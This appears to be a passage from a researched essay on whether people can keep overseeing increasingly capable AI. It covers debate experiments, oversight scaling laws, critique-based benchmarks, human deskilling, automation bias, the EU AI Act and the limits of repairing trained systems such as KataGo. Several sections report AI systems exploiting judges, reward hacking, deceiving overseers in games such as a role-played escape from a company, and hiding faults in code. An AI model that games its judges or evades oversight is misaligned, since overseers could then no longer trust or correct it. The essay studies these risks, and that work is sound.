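In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. They quoted relevant passages, which gave the judge new information. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The water plan is more like the second case, since the minister has the whole plan but can't evaluate it.

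The largest recent test with people produced more hopeful results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 participants for several versions of an experiment about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, one of them true. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short speeches each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single adviser, which argued for the true statement in some runs and the false one in others, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

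The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the low starting point makes it look larger than it is. Choosing at random the second time would have raised accuracy to 50%, and 57.6% is not far above that. Across the groups that read debates, participants who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in those groups. A cautious institution might therefore act only on confident verdicts, though this would leave many questions undecided.

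If human judges are too slow or too expensive, a weaker AI system could do the judging, but this worked less reliably. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Experiments by Elasky and colleagues may partly explain why. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the second model's response helped the judge in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two.

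The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. For example, if the critic claimed that a program fails on an empty list, the judge could trace what the program does with one. In the two combinations where debate failed, the judges checked less after a critic objected and treated the objection as one more opinion. Rounds of argument after the first criticism added no measurable benefit. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and all the tasks had answers that a computer could check.

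Debate may also be useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution, the first replies, and a model judge decides. Carro and colleagues credit this work with the first evidence that such training reduces reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing the task well. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge while getting better at mathematics.

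### When the judges agree

More judges might help if they meet Goldman's condition of independence. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

The same study compared seven-judge panels made up of copies of one AI model with panels that mixed different models and personas. The researchers told each judge to hold either the right or the wrong general view of a topic, had the judges read a debate, and then let them deliberate. In the single-model panels, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Diversity seems to have protected the correct minority.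 But companies train their models on much of the same text, so even different models may share some mistakes.

### What happens as the gap grows

Future systems may be much further ahead of their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes with the gap, using Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to predict results. They had language models play games in which one player tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. If the first has a rating of *H* in a game and the overseer has *G*, the overseer's chance of winning is

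1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

A common hope is to close a large gap in ability with a chain, in which people or trusted models supervise a slightly stronger model, which then supervises a stronger one. Engels and colleagues worked out how long such a chain should be. Suppose a game favours the overseer, so that its rating is 400 points higher when the two models are equally capable. Suppose also that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. People want to supervise a system 800 points more capable than their first trusted model. In a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each contest is even, so the chance of winning both is 25%. With four steps of 200 points, the overseer wins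 each contest 76% of the time and all four 33% of the time. With eight steps, the chance of winning every contest falls to 27% because there are more of them. The four-step chain does much better than a single step in this example, but it still fails about two times in three.

For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated the overseer's best chance in each of their games:

- 13.5% in Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden killer
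- 10.0% when one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the code
- 9.4% in a role-played attempt by an AI system to escape from a company
- 51.7% in debate

A judge in Debate could be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, which makes its large lead over the other games less impressive. The figures are extrapolated from simple games between models that are now old, and the players were instructed to deceive. An honest system that makes mistakes should be easier to supervise than one that hides them. The estimates are therefore better evidence of the problem's direction than of its size.

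### Exams that nobody can mark

The minister could also go by the machine's credentials, if people could still examine it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, argue that the usual kind of exam, a set of questions with an answer key, is breaking down. They call the situation in which such exams can no longer measure significant progress in the best models the post-comprehension regime. One or more of four conditions hold in it:

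1. People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough to distinguish the best models.
2. There is no trustworthy answer key, because people can't practically verify even an answer that a model proposes.
3. People can't evaluate a complete answer.
4. Labels such as "hard" stop meaning much, because people can't tell a difficult question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

Because meeting any one condition is enough, the term covers very different situations. People might run out of hard questions but still be able to mark the answers, which would make models harder to compare but would not threaten oversight. Only the second and third conditions matter for incomprehensible failures.

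Marro and colleagues think that people can often recognise an error in work they couldn't judge as a whole. They call a short piece of evidence that something is wrong a witness. Suppose a machine submits a long proof that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number *n*. A critic replies that it fails at n = 40. The judge can ignore the proof and work out

40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41

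which is not prime. A failing test case does the same for a program. A witness requires much less of the judge than a full formal proof, since she only has to understand one claim about one part of the answer.

Their protocol replaces the answer key with criticism. A model writes a question and its own answer, and the other models criticize both. A single successful criticism removes the question. The other models then answer the remaining questions, and each question's author accepts each answer or names a specific error in it. The two models may argue about the alleged error for up to five turns each. A panel of other models decides whether the criticism is right, and if the panel isn't unanimous, a person decides. An answer counts as correct if no criticism of it succeeds.

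They tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 44 areas of mathematics. That gave 352 questions and 2,464 pairs of a question and a model that had to answer it, of which 1,897 remained after the first stage. The resulting ranking of the models agreed well with their scores in three mathematics competitions. More surprisingly, the ranking hardly changed when a weak model replaced the human judges. Even GPT-3.5, which could answer few of the questions, could usually tell whether an alleged error was real.

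This is good evidence that judging a specific criticism is easier than answering the question. It is weaker evidence about human judges, because people decided only 61 claims in the main run and another 125 in preliminary work. These judges had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. A good graduate student could also answer many of the questions. The experiment used weak models to imitate people judging work beyond their expertise, but its human judges mostly had the expertise they needed.

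An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. The formula above gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, so a critic who tried the first 40 numbers would find no error. Marro and colleagues acknowledge this, and their data contain examples. They had another model compare 3,779 pairs of answers that no critic had refuted, each pair answering the same question. In 160 pairs (4.2%), the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one of them must have been wrong. This almost never happened when both answers came from the strongest models, which may have made fewer mistakes or may have made the same ones.

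The method also requires each error to have a witness, meaning specific evidence of the error that a judge can check. A mistake in a dam's design calculations has one, but a plan to build a dam when it would have been better to move the farms may not, because its mistake is leaving out an alternative. Marro and colleagues leave open whether their approach works for policy analysis. They also assume that a judge never upholds a false criticism, but the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments sometimes stopped checking.

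### How human judges are doing

Results on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems written by specialists, show how close some of these conditions are. At the end of 2025, the best model that Marro and colleagues mention, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 31.3% of the problems in the hardest tier. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier by September 2026, and Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, declared it saturated.

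In June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version of its problem collection that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The collection had existed since November 2024, and for much of that time people had used it to rank the world's best models. Researchers who relied on it could easily have mistaken a faulty problem for a very hard one, as the fourth condition describes. The experts had been unreliable, but the errors did come to light, and Epoch AI could correct them.

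*Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a case in which human judgment worked well. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two studies that had not yet been published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the studies' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. The agents could evidently produce work that ran but fell short, and people who knew the subject noticed.

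Those authors were unusually well prepared because they had already worked on the same questions. Most people who commission research from a machine will not have done that. Two cases also can't show how often experts would miss a flaw, or whether these authors were right to reject everything they rejected.

Other machines cannot yet safely replace such reviewers. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave frontier models pairs of proposed experiments that were identical except for one deliberate flaw, and asked which was better. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended on which proposal came first. They favoured specific, conventional-looking designs even when the flaw lay in those features. Real reviewing is harder because the reviewer has no sound version of the proposal for comparison.

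People can also try to learn from the machine. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that guided its choice of moves but rarely appeared in human games. They kept the patterns that a second network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that involved these patterns, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. All four did better when they were tested again on new positions.

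The students improved without anyone putting the ideas into words, which is evidence against the view that people can never learn what such a machine knows. But there were only four of them, and practice alone might explain some of the improvement. The researchers had also selected the ideas for being teachable, so nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's knowledge was left out. And the students were among the best chess players in the world and kept up their skills by playing.

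The researchers counted a move as right if AlphaZero would have played it. That is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero wins its games. Hydrologists could study a machine's water plans the same way and learn to predict its recommendations, but they could not quickly tell whether they were learning its insights or its mistakes.

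## How people lose the skill to judge

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves kept up their skill by playing chess. People who supervise machines at work often stop doing the work themselves, and premise 3 depends partly on how this affects them. If they lose their ability because a machine now does the work (deskilling), the gap between overseer and machine would widen even if machines stopped improving.

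### The operator's leftover job

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation*, a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), mostly about industrial plants. An engineer automates a plant because she thinks the human operator is slow and unreliable. But she can automate only the tasks she knows how to, so the operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

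An operator who supervises an automated process no longer practises the skill he needs to take over from the machine. An experienced operator can raise a process to a new temperature smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After years of watching a machine, the experienced operator may be no better than a beginner. If the temperature swings when he takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction. He also takes over only when something unusual has happened, when he needs more skill than usual.

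An operator's knowledge of the plant also fades without use, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching can't replace practice, since people learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have their skills. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone called to an emergency has to act at once, without that preparation.

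Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A good controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a growing leak, for example, the controller may open the inlet a little further every hour. The level looks normal until the inlet is fully open, and by then the leak may be too big to stop.

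The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, taking more factors into account in less time. He therefore can't check in real time whether its decisions are correct, only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if the operator's judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to accept or reject them.

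That claim is too strong for results that are easy to check, such as the factors of a number. Bainbridge was also writing about decisions under time pressure, and she thought that people without that pressure could be impressive problem solvers. A minister with a year to study a water plan is better placed than an operator with a minute to decide. But the computers in her argument followed rules that people had written, so the operator's problem doesn't go away if researchers learn to read neural networks.

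Bainbridge mostly reasoned from older studies, but Stephen Casner and colleagues later tested part of her argument in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They watched 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they rarely did. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. The study was small, and nobody had measured the same pilots before they came to rely on automation. But if the pattern is general, people keep manual skills longer than the skills they need to notice and diagnose a failure.

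The operator in Bainbridge's account had a skill and lost it. Other people never acquire the skill because a machine does the work they would have learned from. Even someone with her skill intact can miss errors if the machine produces work faster than she can read it. These problems can occur together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Nineteen endoscopists

The best-known evidence that AI makes experienced people worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares only examinations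 done without AI, 795 in the three months before the tool arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The fall is statistically significant, though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It may also have another cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the adenomas they missed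 were probably mostly less dangerous.

Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill, especially for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience. They may instead have picked up a habit. An earlier study found that people's eyes move less across the screen when the tool is on, perhaps because they wait for it to mark something. A habit formed that quickly might also disappear within weeks.

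Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

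| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and occur only while doctors still use AI for some of their examinations.

The study by Pedersen and colleagues can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection rates held up over three years, but doctors gain experience in that time, which could hide a loss. A recent review,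 *Augmentation or erosion?*, identified direct evidence on clinical deskilling only in the Polish study, so premise 3 needs more evidence, at least in medicine.

### People who never learned

Researchers cannot compare a newcomer with an earlier, more skilled self, so they teach two groups something new, give one of them AI, and then test both without it. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had software engineers learn a programming library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. This is worrying because people will have to find errors if machines write most of the code. Fan (2026) notes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that the engineers with AI did not even finish significantly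 faster.

The quiz measured what people had learned about one library in one session, and many of them might have caught up later. How they used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who engaged with the material tended to keep what they learned, unlike those who delegated the work. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have chosen the better method.

Several other experiments in Fan's review had similar results. Across trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AI help improved people's immediate performance but made them perform worse once they no longer had it, especially if they had asked for solutions rather than hints. In a study of 120 people by Barcaui (2025), those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026)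 reports that people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. This comparison is weak evidence, because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with access to AI did better on a test than students without it, and part of the advantage remained a week later. The gain was about a quarter of what the other students had learned in the session. AI access also made students more likely to break the rules of the first test, which may have inflated the first result. According to Fan's account of what appears to be the same experiment, students who used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains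 once they could no longer use it.

Most of these studies measured students or other novices over hours or weeks. Fan concludes that they can't show whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population, and that chatbot usage records can't either, because those records don't show what people can do unaided.

Newcomers may also never get the chance to learn on the job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If firms give machines the routine work that juniors used to learn from, they save money immediately but may not notice a shortage of senior staff for ten years. But a gap in employment doesn't measure skill, and young people may be learning elsewhere.

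Something similar could happen in mathematics. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, and that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Park mainly blames budget cuts and institutional disorder, and to a lesser extent the idea that machines will do the mathematics anyway. He is arguing for more funding, but he gives a good example of what the training is for. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, nine mathematicians published a paper the same day that verified the argument and rewrote it so that other mathematicians could follow it. If universities had stopped training people like them 30 years ago, there might have been nobody to do this.

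### More than anyone can read

Reviewers can fall behind without losing any skill. Suppose an engineer needs 10 minutes to review a change to a program properly, and her company's AI agents propose 100 changes a day. Reviewing them all properly would take almost 17 hours. In an eight-hour day, she can spend just under five minutes on each change, or review 48 properly and approve the rest without checking them.

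*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users stop paying close attention to what they are approving after an agent has asked them for permission many times. It also describes how experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. These shortcuts are often sensible, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault. Much of the evidence from coding is self-reported, so it doesn't show how many faults developers miss.

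Records of what happens to the code are more reassuring. A study of 802 developers (He and colleagues, July 2026) found that merge and revert rates stayed flat. The merge rate is the share of proposed changes that a team accepts, and the revert rate is the share that it later undoes. If overloaded reviewers were letting through many more bad changes, the revert rate would probably rise. But teams undo only the changes whose faults they notice, and if the number of changes doubles, a flat revert rate means twice as many reverts. These figures are therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence about faults that take years to appear. The cost of maintaining software that nobody fully understands, which programmers call comprehension debt, would probably also appear late.

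An overloaded reviewer could check a random sample properly instead of skimming everything. If she reviews 48 of the 100 changes and finds three serious faults, she can estimate that the other 52 contain about three more. She won't know which changes contain them, but she will know that she has a problem. She also practises careful reviewing every day.

### What keeps expertise alive

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that experts' intuition is reliable when their field has regularities they can learn and they have practiced for a long time with feedback. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and Philip Tetlock's finding that expertise tends to fail in long-range political prediction. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, people never had much skill at judging thirty-year plans, so relying on machines can't erode that skill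 much.

The threat from deskilling is fairly narrow, because people become experts where they get feedback, and that feedback also lets them check a machine's record. Losing the skill matters most when feedback would come too late to help, as when a plant is overheating or a patient is in surgery. It also matters when people apply a skill they learned on checkable problems to uncheckable ones. For example, a hydrologist who has spent years predicting next week's river levels may spot a bad assumption in a thirty-year plan, but her successor may miss it if a machine now makes those predictions.

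The obvious remedy is to practise without the machine. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift. Where that isn't possible, she recommended simulators, but they can't reproduce unforeseen faults. To prepare for extreme situations, operators therefore have to learn general strategies rather than responses to particular faults. She thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the most investment in training.

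The colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that practice is enough. After the tool arrived, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, which is far more practice than most employers would pay for, yet their detection rate fell. If they had got into the habit of waiting for the machine's marks, more unassisted examinations might not have helped unless someone also told them what they were missing. Casner and colleagues' study of pilots suggests that the content of the practice matters too, because an hour of hand-flying would exercise the skill that the pilots had mostly kept.

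Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention, and the research on half-hour limits supports this for people who watch screens. But rotation won't preserve a skill that overseers don't use, so it would have to include shifts in which they do the work themselves.

Explanations might help overseers stay engaged, but people often find them persuasive whether or not the answer is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation even when it was wrong. Withholding the advice at first seems to work better. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs in which people had to request the machine's advice, wait for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs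 than when they simply received a recommendation with an explanation. They also disliked the designs that helped most, which may be why few products use them.

The same principle seems to apply to learning. Fan describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Those with access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Another group, whose version gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice, with no detectable loss in the exam. The model is now old, but a developer can still choose whether an assistant gives hints or answers.

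### A legal duty to be competent

Many laws rely on people being able to correct a machine's mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its outputs correctly, override them and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another article requires organisations to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't specify how to measure or maintain that competence.

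An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer can intervene usefully only if she recognises that something is wrong and has the power to act. The law can give her that power, but if she lacks the understanding, her oversight may create an illusion of control and make her responsible for harm she couldn't have prevented.

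In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had made up. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Expertise evidently helps people resist wrong suggestions, so losing it would weaken oversight, though even the experts accepted many wrong suggestions. The suggestions included many more errors than a good system would make.

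*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combinations tended to do better when the person was better at the task than the AI, and worse when the AI was better. Most of the AI systems tested were much weaker than today's, and AI now outperforms people in more kinds of work.

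These results concern people who judge one output at a time, but oversight can take other forms. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a radiologist who corrects a single report, a developer who looks for a decline in accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer who can order the hospital to retrain the system. The developer may catch a pattern of errors that no radiologist could see in a single scan. People can also use a stop button without understanding the machine, as long as they have some signal for when to press it.

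In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

Airports already collect such evidence. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, record whether the screener notices, and then tell her it was a test. A hospital could plant errors in a program's reports in the same way, which would also give doctors practice and feedback. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it, but this is less of a problem if they learn straight away which failures were fake. The harder problem is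 that whoever plants the errors must know what a wrong answer looks like, so the test can't measure how well people catch errors that nobody would recognise.

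## Diagnosing and repairing failures

An overseer who notices that a machine has failed must still find out why and judge whether a fix will last. Premise 4 is that people will struggle to do this once machines also make the repairs.

### Why a fix can miss its target

The Dalmellington bug in Horizon was in a single routine that failed to close, and engineers could correct it without rewriting the rest of the program. A fault in a trained system usually can't be traced to one part. Engineers mostly repair the system by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. This changes many parameters at once, and those parameters also affect behaviour that was fine before.

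The lending model with two parameters shows the problem on a small scale. Suppose it lends to anyone for whom

income − 0.5 × debts

comes to more than 20, in thousands of pounds. A young doctor who earns 60 and owes 100 scores 60 − 50 = 10, so the bank refuses her, although she would have repaid. An engineer lowers the weight on debts from 0.5 to 0.3. The doctor now scores 30 and gets her loan. But a shopkeeper who earns 40 and owes 60, whom the model had rightly refused with a score of 10, now scores 22 and gets a loan he can't repay. If the engineer tests the new model only on the doctor, she will think the repair worked.

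She could find the side effect by hand in a model with two parameters, but in one with billions she has to run tests, and she finds only the side effects she tests for. A large network can also learn too little from the repair. After more training on indebted doctors, it may accept them but still refuse indebted dentists, because it has learned something about doctors and nothing about debts that come with a secure career. The network passes the original test whether the repair has side effects or teaches it too little.

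Language models have both problems. One repair method, consistency training, teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the question contains flattery or a trick. It makes models less likely to flatter users, but it can also reinforce bad tendencies a model already has, according to evidence cited in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

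A fault is even harder to locate in an agent, where a language model is only one component. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and surveyed 80. They point out that when such an agent goes wrong, there may be no single faulty line of code to correct. The fault may lie in the model, the program around it, a tool the agent uses, or their interaction. An agent's behaviour can also change when the company that supplies the model updates it, even if the agent's builders have changed nothing.

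Chance makes repairs harder to judge too. One interviewee could run the same agent twice and get different scores, and didn't know whether a failure came from bad luck or bad design. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of ten. An engineer changes something and then sees 20 runs without the error. If her change did nothing, the probability of this would still be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

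### The Go program that kept losing

The best-documented case of a repair that did not last involves KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. An opponent can lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then surround the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

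Tony Wang and colleagues discovered this weakness by training a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats, and it could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. KataGo looks ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that it could win even when KataGo used ten million. A member of the team, a Go expert, then learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

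This failure was easy to recognise, because the rules determine who has won and a Go player can see the captured ring on the board. People could also describe the program's mistake well enough to teach novices how to defend against it.

They were less sure why a superhuman program would make such a mistake. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested one possible cause. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might miss that a long chain of stones closes into a ring. The researchers trained a strong Go program on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it lost to the same kind of attack. They now think the most likely cause is self-play. A program that only plays against itself may learn to judge which groups are safe in a way that works for almost every shape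 except rings. Its opponent makes the same mistake, so never exploits it. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it mainly by ruling out the alternative.

KataGo's developer began repairing the program in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games (at first 0.08%) from positions typical of the attack. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the repaired program, the adversary won 92% of games. This further training used 8% as much computing power as the defence.

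They also tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained until it could beat KataGo again or ran out of computing power. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained against. The table shows how repaired versions did against adversaries they had not seen.

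| Repaired program | New attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

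The rows are not directly comparable, because more search generally makes the program harder to beat. In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones to set up a recapture of one that was forbidden by a rule against repeating positions.

The last row shows most clearly how little the old tests had established. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat. It used another variant of the ring. To people, these variants differ only subtly and are all about equally easy to defend against. The program had apparently learned to handle the particular rings it had encountered, but not what they had in common. The repairs did help somewhat. When the program searched deeply, attackers won less often than they had before the repairs.

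Tseng and colleagues think that a robust Go program may be possible but will probably need significant design changes. The newest version of KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, so their results can't show whether a new adversary would still beat today's version.

Premise 4, though, requires both that repairs fail and that people can't tell. In Go they could tell quite easily, because anyone with enough computers can train a new adversary and count its wins. If the developer had tested only against the original adversary, he would have had every reason to think the problem solved. Go therefore shows that a failure can be much easier to recognise than to repair, but also that people can judge a repair they don't understand when they have a good enough way of attacking it.

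### Code that nobody has read

Ordinary software should be easier to repair than a neural network because an engineer can read it, but an overloaded reviewer may not have time to. The result is comprehension debt, the gap between what a team understands of its software and what it must understand to maintain it safely. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) traces the term to Jason Gorman.

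Ahmad studied 621 diary entries by 207 students on an eight-week software project. He found that the students who most needed to check the machine's code were the least able to, because they had turned to it for knowledge they lacked. Professionals report related problems. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources such as blog posts and company articles, and concluded that cognitive debt can build up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. They add that it does little harm if one programmer doesn't understand something, as long as a colleague does.

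Lyu and colleagues found that some teams took on the debt knowingly. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another organisation went from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. The code is also harder to read than it needs to be, because agents tend to add new code without reorganising the old. A reader may find the same thousand lines in two places and be unable to tell easily which copy matters.

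Some teams have responded by giving maintenance back to the AI. One interviewee described giving a bug to an AI system and asking it to find and fix the cause. The interviewee then ran regression tests, which repeat old checks to see whether anything that used to work has broken. In the survey, 53.9% of respondents rated this approach effective, the lowest rating for any of the 12 practices covered. The highest rating, 83.8%, was for writing down a project's recurring pitfalls and conventions so that agents can use them. These ratings are opinions, and nobody checked how long the repairs lasted. But the respondents build such agents professionally, so they had little reason to underrate them.

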